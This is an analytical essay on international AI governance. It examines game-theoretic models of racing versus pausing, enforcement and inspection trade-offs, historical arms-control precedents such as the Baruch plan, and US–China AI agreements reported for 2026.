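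Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a loss of control has to look before pausing is in a state's own interest. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. In the model, a safe win is worth 1. If the winner takes everything, losing to a rival that keeps control of its AI is worth 0. The harm to each state from a catastrophe is some multiple of the value of a safe win. Racing is faster but carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, while pausing removes the risk. The pause is temporary, so one state eventually gets superintelligence.

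For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race with little technical uncertainty, the paper's formulas give these results:

| How bad a catastrophe looks, compared with the value of a safe win | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.6 times | Both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 times | Each pauses if it expects the other to |
| More than 8.9 times | Each pauses whatever the other does |

A smaller prize makes pausing easier. If the loser keeps 30 percent of the value of winning, the lower threshold falls from 1.6 to 0.8.

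The results also change when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would have an 88 percent chance of winning if both paused. It prefers to pause, even alone, once a catastrophe looks about 1.4 times as bad as a safe win is good. The follower keeps racing until that ratio reaches about 3.6. Between these values, the leader holds back while the follower tries to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". An enforcer would be useful there, but only against the follower.

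Katzke and Futerman count a rival's decisive victory and a loss of control as equally bad. On the scale that Roussel and colleagues use, this puts the severity of a catastrophe at 0, far below the 1.6 that two evenly matched states would need to show restraint. At 0, such states would pause only if racing carried about a 50 percent risk of catastrophe. Katzke and Futerman still expect restraint because they also count war and political upheaval at home among the dangers of racing, which Roussel and colleagues leave out. The disagreement is mostly about how much a government would expect to suffer from trying to win.

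Roussel and colleagues believe governments increasingly fear losing control. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, and the declaration by 28 countries at the Bletchley Park summit. This is weak evidence of what leaders would do in a race. In January 2025 President Trump revoked one of the measures they cite, an American executive order on AI safety, and American polls are a poor guide to opinion in Beijing. Neither A nor B could safely assume that the other had no wish to cheat, so the claim that cheating is advantageous is probably true often enough to plan for.

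### Why B's promise may not last

If B does want to cheat, A might still deter B without outside help by threatening to restart its own programme or, as a last resort, to go to war. Neither threat is simple, because racing and war would harm A as well.

War destroys things that both sides want, so some settlement would usually leave both better off than fighting. James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach one. Part of his answer is that each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has reasons to misrepresent them. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the chances were even. Japan knew far more about its own army's recent reforms. The Russians might have compromised if they had known as much, but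 they had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its forces.

Inspectors whom both sides trust could help with this problem by telling A how many chips B has, since A would discount anything B said about itself. They can do much less about the commitment problem, which is the other part of Fearon's answer and arises even if each side knows everything about the other.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows how a commitment problem works. Suppose A and B share a benefit every year, such as control over AI. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of the benefit and give the rest to the winner. B has a 40 percent chance of winning a war this year, but will have 70 percent next year.

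- By fighting now, A can expect 60 percent of the remaining 0.8, or 0.48 a year.
- From next year, B could expect 70 percent of 0.8, or 0.56, by fighting, so it will not settle for less.
- That leaves A with at most 0.44 a year, so A prefers to fight now.

An even split would give each side 0.5 a year, more than either could expect from a war this year. But B cannot credibly promise to accept 0.5 once it is strong enough to demand 0.56. A might get the whole benefit this year as compensation, but one good year matters little to a patient state. If B's chance of winning were to rise only to 60 percent, B would settle for 0.48, leaving A with up to 0.52 and no reason to fight. When war destroys a fifth of the benefit, a shift of more than 25 percentage points in the chance of winning creates a risk of war.

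Perfect monitoring would not have prevented war in this example, since A already knew exactly how strong B would be. It might even make war more likely. Powell points out that Britain went to war in 1939 as it became surer that it was facing an adversary it was unwilling to satisfy. An enforcer could help by holding B to the even split or by keeping B from becoming so strong. A limit on compute could also slow B's rise, but only if B kept to it.

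How serious this is for AI depends on how much military power the technology would shift, and how fast. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's two explanations to the period before one state develops superintelligence and argues that the commitment problem in particular creates a significant risk of pre-emptive war. But Fearon's own recent view is that AGI would provide neither a disarming first strike nor a perfect missile defence. If he is right, a nuclear-armed state that lost the race could still resist the winner, and the shift in power might be too small to justify a war.

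A's threat to restart its programme has a similar weakness. As Gan shows, as the pause goes on, A may respond too late, or may find a renewed race so dangerous that it would rather let B advance. Anyone who thinks A and B can police each other indefinitely has to explain how they would avoid both problems.

### What a penalty would add

Gan's model contains no outside penalty. If A catches B cheating in time, B ends up in a race. The figures that follow come from an extension of the model, not from Gan's paper. The extension assumes that an enforcer always imposes an extra loss, *F*, on a cheat caught in time.

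In the original model, B gets 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 from a successful breakout and 1.0 from a race. With the penalty, a caught cheat gets 1.0 − *F*. To deter B, the agency must discover an ongoing breach at a monthly rate of at least

*m* = ln((2.2 + *F*) / (1.5 + *F*)) / *w*

where *w* is the response window in months. If *F* is 1, the penalty wipes out everything B would have got from the race. The agency then needs only a 22 percent chance of catching B in time, compared with 32 percent without a penalty. The critical window, below which the countries will not pay for enough monitoring, falls from 6.89 months to about 4.4. With the same growth in compute, the last month in which the agreement can hold moves from 18.9 to about 30.6.

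A finite penalty cannot make the agreement permanent, because B's catch-up time falls towards zero as compute grows and eventually drops below any critical window. Even if *F* were 10, four times what B gets from mutual restraint, A would still need about a month to respond.

The calculation so far assumes that the enforcer never punishes an innocent country. Suppose instead that each complying country has a 10 percent chance of being wrongly penalised at some point, and that the pause continues afterwards. Complying is then less valuable, which weakens deterrence and makes each country less willing to pay for monitoring.

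| Penalty (*F*) | Critical window without false punishment (months) | Critical window with a 10 percent chance of false punishment (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 1 | 4.4 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 8.1 |

If the enforcer sometimes punishes innocent countries, a penalty of 1 extends the agreement only to about month 25. A penalty of 3 or 4 does somewhat better, but with a penalty of 10 the agreement ends at about month 14, earlier than with no enforcer. At 15, an innocent country would expect to lose all of the 1.5 it gains from restraint, so it would refuse to join. Harsh penalties therefore make sense only if the evidence is very good.

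Maintaining an enforcer also costs money. If a penalty of 1 never fell on an innocent country but the enforcer cost each country more than about 0.53 on Gan's scale, the agreement would end sooner than without an enforcer.

An outside penalty would be most valuable when A's threat to restart is not credible, as in the first six months of the pause in Gan's most dangerous scenario. An enforcer could punish B without a race. If B still gained 0.7 more from a breakout than from restraint, and the agency had a 50 percent chance of catching it, a penalty of 1.4 would be enough to cancel the gain. This is perhaps the best argument for an enforcer, since it applies when both states most fear a race.

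### Who could punish a nuclear power

In practice, a penalty of 1 would be very hard to impose on the United States or China, because no third country could defeat either of them and each could veto action by the UN Security Council. The agency would have to rely on sanctions, devices installed in advance or armed force supplied by the rival.

Katzke and Futerman think a rival might gamble on a limited attack to stop the other side from completing its superintelligence, because letting it finish would be about as bad for the rival as full nuclear retaliation. An agency could help the attacker choose its targets and justify its decision, but it could not make nuclear retaliation less likely, except perhaps by persuading the other side that the attack had a narrow purpose.

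An enforcer that might back down deters much less. If B thinks there is only a 30 percent chance that the enforcer will impose a penalty of 1, the penalty counts as 0.3 in the extended model, and the agreement lasts until about month 23 instead of month 30.6. B would have good reason to think the chance was low, because after the breach the enforcing states would have to decide whether to risk a war over something they could no longer undo.

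The penalty also has to be imposed before B becomes too strong to punish. A decisive strategic advantage would by definition let B refuse the penalty, so the threat is weakest against the kind of breakout that A most fears. If B could certainly be punished after overtaking A, a penalty of just over 0.7 would cancel its gain, even if the agency took years to find the breach.

Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states could change their incentives when survival is at stake. Their argument is about promises to cooperate, but it also applies to penalties. If B believes that whoever builds superintelligence first will rule everyone else, it will accept years of lost trade to avoid coming second.

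Enforcement looks much more practical against third countries. If the United States and China both supported the agency, they could cut off a smaller country's supply of chips, and few governments could resist both of them. An agreement might therefore need enforcement powers against third countries even if A and B could only monitor each other. Those powers would give B less reason to fear that its restraint was helping another state catch up.

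Building limits into the chips or keeping them in a third country would avoid much of the difficulty of enforcing restraint on A and B themselves, if both accepted such measures before any dispute.

### What would restrain the enforcer

An enforcement agency that can stop B can also be used to dominate it. If A gained control of the agency, it could invent a violation and shut down B's chips. The agency may promise to act only against violators, but B has no way to hold it to that promise, so the commitment problem recurs between B and the agency. Giving A and B each a veto, as the MIRI agreement does, protects them but leaves the agency unable to enforce anything against either. Requiring the votes of several other states instead works only if A and B each trust those states not to side with the other.

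Disarmament itself can also give B a reason to fight. Powell studies disputes over sources of military power, such as the Golan Heights, which Israel captured from Syria in 1967. A state that gives up such a position becomes weaker and can expect further demands. In a model by Fearon that Powell examines, the weaker state keeps conceding and never fights if each concession shifts the balance of power only slightly, but a large enough shift leads to war. In Powell's version, if war would destroy a fifth of what the states are fighting over, war requires a shift of at least 25 percentage points in the chance of winning.

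Chips might be a source of power in the same way. If giving up one data centre made little difference to B's chances in a war, B could hand over its data centres one at a time without ever having a strong reason to fight. If ordered to surrender them all at once, B might see fighting as its last chance. The agency would therefore do best to disarm B in small steps, but A would want the agency to act fast, because B might be using its remaining chips to break out.

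Powell shows that when striking first brings a large enough advantage, there may be no settlement that both sides prefer to an immediate attack. With a fifth of the benefit at risk, an advantage is large enough if a state's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher when it attacks than when it waits to be attacked. Under those conditions, it would be dangerous to give B a closure order warning of a strike in a few days. The order would be safer if B's most important forces could survive the strike, since B would then lose little by waiting.

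### Whether states comply without punishment

States comply with most treaties most of the time, though few treaties have anything like an enforcement agency. In *On Compliance* (1993), the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that this is to be expected, because states negotiate treaties that suit their interests, feel some obligation to keep their word, and would need considerable time and effort to reconsider every commitment each time it came up. When states break the rules, the cause is often an unclear text, a government's inability to control what happens on its territory, or the time it takes to adapt to new obligations. On this view, the remedy is usually clarification, technical help and patient argument, because a penalty would not fix the cause.

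Such causes are easy to imagine in an AI pause. B's engineers might think that adapting an existing model does not count as training. B's government might not know what one of its companies was running. In either case, inspectors who asked questions and explained the rules would do more good than an enforcer, and would be less likely to drive B out of the agreement.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that the high rate of compliance reflects a selection effect, because states mostly sign treaties that require little of them. A government that promises to do roughly what it would have done anyway has no reason to cheat, so its compliance is not evidence of how it would behave under a more demanding treaty. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom measure the depth of an agreement by how far it makes states depart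 from what they would otherwise have done. Deeper agreements tend to offer a larger gain from cheating, so they need a stronger threat of punishment to hold.

A pause in frontier AI looks deep by that measure, because the two leading states would have to stop work in which their companies are investing enormous sums, and let foreigners check that it had stopped. The record of routine treaty compliance is therefore poor evidence that A and B would keep to a pause. However, if Katzke and Futerman are right that an informed government would not want to build superintelligence as long as nobody else did, the pause would require much less of such a government than it appears to. The two sides of the compliance debate would then recommend different agencies for the same treaty, depending on what B's leaders believed about the dangers of AI.

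Downs and colleagues show that a deep agreement needs a credible penalty, but not that an outsider must impose it. Their reasoning works just as well if the injured states punish a violator by withdrawing their cooperation, as A does when it restarts its programme. It leaves open whether A could supply a credible penalty.

### Fines in the laboratory

Experiments can separate the effect of punishment from the effect of agreement, which is hard to do with treaties. In *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992), Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner had groups of eight people share a resource they could overuse. In each round, every player divided 25 tokens between the common resource and a safe investment with a fixed return. The resource gave high returns when the group invested little in it, but returns fell as the group invested more, so each player was tempted to overuse it.

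The researchers compared groups whose members could talk, groups whose members could fine each other, and groups whose members could do both. No outsider decided who had misbehaved, and a player had to pay a fee, smaller than the fine, to fine another player.

| What the players could do | Share of the maximum gain from the resource | Share after subtracting fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | 21% |
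| Fine, but not talk | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Talk repeatedly | 73% | 73% |
| Talk once, with fines imposed by the rules | 85% | 67% |
| Talk once, and choose to have fines | 93% | 90% |

Fines without discussion improved behaviour but cost so much that the groups ended up worse off than those with no fines. Players mostly fined people who had taken too much, but some used fines for revenge. Repeated discussion helped a great deal, even without fines. The best results came from groups that discussed the problem, agreed on a limit and voted to fine anyone who exceeded it. They rarely needed the fines, so they lost little to them.

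This suggests that A and B should agree on the limit and the penalties together, and that imposing an enforcer on them might make matters worse. The players also policed themselves, which is evidence that punishment doesn't require an outsider. But only a few groups could choose to adopt fines, and those that did may have been more cooperative to begin with.

The setting was also much easier than an AI pause. Players could see from the records what others had done, so they did not have to act on false alarms or search for hidden sites. A fine cost the victim cents and could not start a war. No player could win for good by cheating once, whereas in an AI pause A would fear that B could.

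### A mediator instead of an arbitrator

An agency without enforcement powers could propose terms as well as monitor. In *Mediation and Peace* (2015), Johannes Hörner, Massimo Morelli and Francesco Squintani compared an arbitrator, who can impose a settlement, with a mediator, who can only recommend one. In their model, two rivals dispute a prize, and a war would destroy part of it. Each rival knows whether it is strong or weak, but not whether the other is. Either can reject the mediator's recommendation and fight.

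The mediator can prevent as many wars as the arbitrator. It hears from both sides in confidence. If it always recommended a poor deal for a weak side, a strong rival could work out from the recommendation that its opponent was weak, and might decide to fight for more. The mediator avoids this by sometimes making the same recommendation for different combinations of strength. The strong side then cannot tell whether its opponent is weak, and accepts terms that give it as much on average as the arbitrator would. The rivals cannot get the same result by talking directly, because each would hear what the other said.

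An AI agency could use this method in a dispute over, say, how much compute each side may keep. B might tell the agency how capable its best model was, as long as A learned only the recommended limits. But A wants a monitor to report what it finds. If the agency has to tell A everything, it cannot hide B's weakness, and B will be less willing to reveal it. An agency that did both jobs would need strict rules on what it passed on. It might report breaches of the agreed limit but not the capabilities of a state that complied.

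The result also applies to a single settlement between rivals whose strength does not change afterwards. A mediator can solve the problem of private information that kept Russia and Japan from compromising, but not the commitment problem. If B's chance of winning a war later rose from 40 to 70 percent, B could reject terms it had once accepted, and the mediator could only recommend new ones. A mediator could still arrange a series of short agreements and bring A and B back to negotiate before either had gained much. In Powell's example, each agreement would have to end before the balance had shifted by 25 percentage points, and A would have to be confident that the next one would not leave it worse off than fighting.

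## What rival governments would consent to

A and B would have to agree to create an agency before it could monitor, mediate or punish anything, and they may not accept even monitoring. Gan's model includes what both countries pay for inspections but not the secrets that inspectors might take home. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) treats the cost of inspectors as trivial compared with the cost of an arms race or a war, and concentrates on what a state loses when a rival looks inside its programme.

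### Enough transparency, but not too much

In Coe and Vaynman's model, state B can secretly build up its arms, and state A can respond with an attack, sanctions or a build-up of its own, all of which are costly. A deal to avoid this must make A likely enough to detect cheating that B would rather comply, but the inspections must not reveal so much that A would rather use the information against B than keep the deal. Coe and Vaynman call this tension the transparency–security trade-off.

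A hypothetical example using their formulas shows how the trade-off can rule out a deal. Suppose states A and B are dividing benefits worth 10 in total over time. Without a deal, A starts a conflict that leaves it with 5.5 and B with 3.5, and destroys the remaining 1. In any period, B can spend 0.1 on secret arming, which has a 20 percent chance of success. If it succeeds, B can claim 8. Both states value each period 10 percent less than the one before.

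If inspections leak nothing useful, B complies as long as A has at least a 74 percent chance of detecting an attempt in the period when B makes it. A's satellites and spies give it only a 50 percent chance, so it needs inspections to make up the difference. The table is based on the assumption that B loses whatever A gains from leaked information in a later conflict.

| What A gains in a conflict from each 10 points of added detection | Detection A needs | Most detection B can safely allow | Is a deal possible? |
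|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74% | 100% | Yes |
| 0.05 | 77% | 92% | Yes |
| 0.1 | 81% | 71% | No |

Leaks strengthen A, so A will concede less to B for complying. This makes B more tempted to cheat, so A needs more detection. Leaks also reduce the amount of inspection B can safely allow. In the last row, no level of inspection is acceptable to both states, even though a deal would preserve the 1 that a conflict destroys.

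How many secrets an inspection exposes depends on the weapon and the country. A small weapon that a state can build quickly at many sites requires more intrusive inspection than a large one that takes longer to build. Inspections also expose more secrets in a country where the army runs the sites and the government hides the state of its economy than in one with a free press and privately owned factories.

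### What earlier rivals let each other see

The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited battleships without any inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count. The same powers failed to limit aircraft and armies. Those limits would have required inspectors to tell a civilian aircraft industry from a military one. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed that its stocks of war material were dangerously low, giving France reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. A government might likewise refuse inspectors because its AI programme is weaker than its rivals believe.

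In the early 1980s the United States proposed that Soviet and American inspectors be allowed to visit missile facilities anywhere and at any time. Coe and Vaynman report that American officials eventually concluded they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would have seen too much. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty provided for narrower inspections. At one production plant, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Both governments accepted this arrangement knowing that it left room for some cheating.

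*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses the negotiations over a nuclear test ban to show that how much cheating to tolerate is a political question. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept, not a finding from seismology. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors.

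### Why data centres are hard to open

Daley applies these lessons to AI using work by Vaynman and Volpe, who separate two features of dual-use technology (technology with both civilian and military uses). One is how easily an outsider can tell the two uses apart. The other is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy rely on the technology. If the uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look more closely, and if the technology is highly integrated, they see more secrets when they look.

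Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But little else happens at such a plant, so a country can admit the IAEA without exposing much of the rest of its military. Satellites were a harder case. In the failed US-Soviet talks of the late 1970s on banning anti-satellite weapons, the Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle, which Washington regarded as a civilian vehicle. American officials later concluded that checking a comprehensive ban would mean letting inspectors examine spacecraft that also carried military secrets.

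Large data centres are easy to see, but the same chips may serve a chatbot and an intelligence agency on the same day. An inspector checking whether a government had exceeded a training limit might also learn how fast that government could mobilise its chips in a crisis, where its bottlenecks were, and how its best laboratory organised a training run.

This could make it hard to clear up the unexplained electricity use at B's data centre, even if B is innocent. Suppose the chips were helping B's navy track submarines. That work is permitted but secret, so B would have to choose between revealing it and looking guilty.

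Separating the largest training projects from military computers, as Katzke and Futerman suggest, would make AI more like nuclear technology, but the agency would have no access to military data centres. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran made a similar compromise. It provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman defend this compromise, arguing that Iran could not safely have accepted more monitoring. Leaving military sites unmonitored would matter more for AI, because a military data centre with enough chips could carry out the whole forbidden training run, while a military base cannot produce a bomb without enriched uranium.

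A and B could instead limit only what satellites can see, as the naval powers limited only battleships. A cap on the number of very large data centres would need few or no inspections, but it would also restrict the commercial services that run in them. Coe and Vaynman mention that, between the wars, the great powers could similarly have made limits on mechanised armies easy to check by banning all motor vehicles. No government would have accepted such a ban, and a cap on data centres might be nearly as unpopular in a country whose economy depended on AI.

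### Inspectors who reveal only the verdict

An agency that told A only whether B had complied would in principle remove the trade-off, but Coe and Vaynman give two reasons why states may not trust such an agency. A may suspect that the inspectors favour B and would keep quiet about cheating. B may suspect that some inspectors are spying for A, as some UN inspectors in Iraq reportedly did for the United States.

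Technology could reduce the need to trust the inspectors. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, argues that a monitoring tool helps only if the state that uses it has "demonstrable control" over what it collects. A camera with a fixed, low resolution gives such control, as does a sensor that the inspected state can switch off between inspections. The inspected state must also be able to confirm that the tool does what was promised, which may require its rival to reveal how it works. No tool can protect a secret that is itself the evidence of compliance. For example, if the agreement requires a state to declare where its data centres are, its rival receives a list of targets.

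Privacy-preserving checks that release only "pass" or "fail" fit Vaynman's description well, and a single verdict reveals very little. Daley is concerned about what a rival could infer from hundreds of them. Regular reports on chip use could reveal how often a laboratory ran experiments, and gaps in the reports could show how reliable its data centres were. A could combine this information with satellite images, job advertisements and research papers. It could also store the data and analyse them years later with better AI, so B has to worry about what A's future systems might find.

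Daley wants designers to measure how much information each check leaks under repeated use, and to let the inspected state see what the monitors collected and kept. He calls this property "filterability" and admits that nobody knows whether designers can achieve it against a determined state. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but this work is still far from a working inspection system.

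He also expects these problems to make each other worse. Fear of spying leads B to restrict access, which leaves A less certain that B is complying. Opponents of the agreement in A then use this uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which make B more afraid of spying. Something like this happened with the test ban. A country can muffle an underground nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed this would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be. For AI, someone could object to any compute threshold by pointing out that a better algorithm might one day make it ineffective.

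Daley recommends that experts from both sides test monitoring tools together before their governments take positions. Scientists from many countries did this for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but it took them two decades, in which time AI chips would have gone through many generations.

Third parties and privacy-preserving checks probably ease the trade-off, which may be enough. In the numerical example, halving the leak makes an impossible deal possible. The agency's finding can leak some information, as long as B loses less from the leak than it would by racing.

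### Why both sides refused in 1946

Inspections could expose a rival government's secrets, but it would remain in charge of its own AI programme. Enforcement would require it to let others decide what happens to that programme, and the first serious attempt to get rival powers to agree to this failed within a year.

In early 1946 the US government asked a committee chaired by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, how the world might control atomic energy. A board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, did most of the work, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of its ideas. The resulting Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and operate every plant that could make material for bombs. Countries could pursue safer activities, such as small research reactors, under licence.

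The report relied on early warning instead of punishment. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that no country could gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its own soil. A seizure would be an unmistakable sign of danger, and any enforcement would come from other states, which would have time to respond and comparable plants to use in their response.

Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, thought it too weak. His version added swift and certain punishment for violators and denied the permanent members of the Security Council a veto over that punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only once the control system was working. Acheson thought talk of punishment added nothing to a treaty and would probably ensure that Moscow rejected it. If a great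 power broke the agreement, other states would face the possibility of war whatever the voting rules were.

Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out controls later. The Soviet Union also insisted on keeping the veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but no agreement followed. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

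Washington feared that it would destroy its bombs while the Soviet Union built some in secret, leaving nothing to offset the large Soviet army in Europe. Moscow feared an authority in which the United States and its friends had a majority. The authority's staff would have mapped Soviet mines and industry, and the Soviet Union would have had no veto to stop the majority from approving a war. The United States would have kept its bombs throughout the transition, and its scientists would have known how to make more afterwards. Each side's proposal required the other to take its risk first, so both proposals ran into the commitment problem.

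Historians disagree about whether a better offer could have succeeded. Barton Bernstein argued in the 1970s that neither government was prepared to take the risks that the other required. On that account, the terms mattered, and Baruch's additions did some harm. David Holloway concluded in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Stalin was determined to have his own bomb, in which case no change in the terms would have helped. Moscow's objections to inspection and international ownership suggest that the dispute over the veto was at most one obstacle among several.

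Trust in inspectors had not improved by 1951. Coe and Vaynman quote an American intelligence report from that year, which found that more thorough inspections would make concealment harder for the Soviet Union but would also expose more American secrets. The report recommended limiting inspections.

In 1946 the Soviet Union was behind in nuclear technology but expected to catch up, so an agreement that froze the technology would have made its inferiority permanent. China's position in AI today is similar. The American broadcaster VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation.

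### The veto today

Baruch's problem remains in the UN Charter. The Security Council needs nine of its 15 members to approve any substantive decision, and China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States can each veto it. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement, but a permanent member can still veto sanctions or force against itself. Each of the five can also block an amendment to remove the veto, because Charter amendments take effect only if all five ratify them.

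Other states can partly work around a Security Council veto. Since 2022 the General Assembly has met to debate each veto, which adds publicity. It can also recommend sanctions, though it cannot order them.

Under the Iran deal, no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the return of sanctions. If a party to the deal complained of serious non-compliance, earlier UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could force their return by vetoing that vote. A and B could write a similar rule into an AI agreement, with trade restrictions returning automatically after a complaint, but each would then be giving the other the power to punish it on a mere accusation. Iran accepted this to escape severe sanctions already in force, and neither the United States nor China is in such a weak position.

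### What a leader could offer in return

A government might accept more oversight if it got something in return, but money may not work. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) argues that a leader in a technology race cannot credibly promise to keep paying a follower to stay out.

Suppose B is two years behind A and could still mount a serious challenge at up to three years behind. If B stops and A continues, B will be four years behind after two years. B can then no longer threaten to catch up, so A has no reason to keep paying B to stop. B can foresee this from the start, so it refuses the deal. A single large payment in advance also fails, because B can take the money and race anyway.

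Stafford and Trager propose sharing technology instead. B gives up the most dangerous line of research, and A passes on some of its other discoveries. If these discoveries keep B about two years behind A, B can still threaten to resume the race, so A has a reason to keep honouring the deal. B avoids the expense of repeating A's research, and it avoids some of A's mistakes because A has already tested what it shares. Stafford and Trager find that such bargains can hold even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

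The precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that gave up nuclear weapons could receive help with civilian nuclear power. Only nine states have built the bomb, although about 40 could. Stafford and Trager partly credit technology sharing, along with the protection some countries receive from nuclear-armed allies. Critics reply that civilian help has also spread knowledge useful for weapons.

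That objection is stronger for AI, because an improvement in a harmless model may also improve a dangerous one. When the prize for winning is large, the bargain also works only if the gap between the rivals is moderate. A leader far ahead has no need to share, and a follower close behind probably thinks its chance of winning is too good to give up. If Wildeford and Delaney are right that the United States and China are only months apart, the gap may already be too small.

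The bargain also does not produce a pause. A keeps working towards the most powerful AI while B agrees to come second, which is hard to accept for a government that fears domination by whoever comes first. Sharing safety research during a mutual pause would be easier to accept, and in Gan's model it also makes the pause last longer.

Washington could offer China chips instead of discoveries. It already licenses the export of some Nvidia processors to China, such as the H200, according to VOA. The United States could stop sales if China broke an agreement, but the chips already delivered would have shortened the time it had to respond. The politics are also unfavourable, because President Trump has made clear that he does not want to share the American lead with China. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said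 in November that Washington would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China.

### What Washington and Beijing had accepted by December 2026

At the end of 2026 the United States and China were talking about AI and had agreed to warn each other of accidents, but they had announced no limit on how far or how fast either could develop it. The Trump administration calls AI "superintelligence", so its "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China covers AI in general.

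Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed at the White House in September to continue this dialogue and set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such events, and then agree on how serious an incident had to be to be reported through the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to cover serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

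The incident channel most resembles the weakest oversight power, under which states file declarations. But each government would report on itself after something had gone wrong, and no agency would look for gaps. B would not have to explain why a data centre was using too much electricity, though A would have someone to ask.

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him saying they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Exchanging test methods would show each side how the other looks for dangers, but not which models the other has or what its tests found.

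Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. He counted this among the main achievements of the trip (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, as quoted by Rediff, Xi urged the two countries to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, which is broader than Bessent's version and less specific about war.

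Even a written promise of human control would be very hard to monitor. An inspector might confirm that an officer has to approve a strike, but not whether the officer thinks about it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. The promise also requires little sacrifice in the race to build better AI, and Bessent said that it had nothing to do with competition. By the measure Downs and colleagues use, this makes it a shallow agreement, and keeping it would be little evidence that the two countries could keep a pause.

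Both leaders have spoken of safety rules, but Washington has ruled out slowing down for them. In *Bessent*, a report for The Epoch Times, Frudd (2026) quotes Trump as supporting "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value. Trump also said that "whoever wins SI wins". In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", which would seem to cover an agency with power over American data centres. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race* (2026), Bessent had said more bluntly in September that if China pulled away in AI, "then nothing else would matter".

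Some American politicians disagree, including Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, who has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. The remarks that Xinhua attributed to Xi would not require China to slow development, since a state can try to keep AI under human control while building it as fast as it can.

China has also founded its own international body. In July, representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes the organisation's purpose as promoting cooperation and making AI beneficial, safe and fair, and mentions no limits or inspections. An organisation that Beijing founded and hosts would also struggle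 to serve as the neutral third party in Coe and Vaynman's sense, because Washington would doubt that it would report Chinese cheating.

| Arrangement in 2026 | What governments do | Place on the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Cooperate on AI and its governance | Below the lowest rung |
| US–China incident channel | Warn each other of serious incidents | Close to declarations, but nobody checks them |
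| Exchange of testing methods (expected) | Describe how they evaluate models | Below the lowest rung |
| Shenzhen understanding | Keep humans involved in military decisions | A limit without monitoring |

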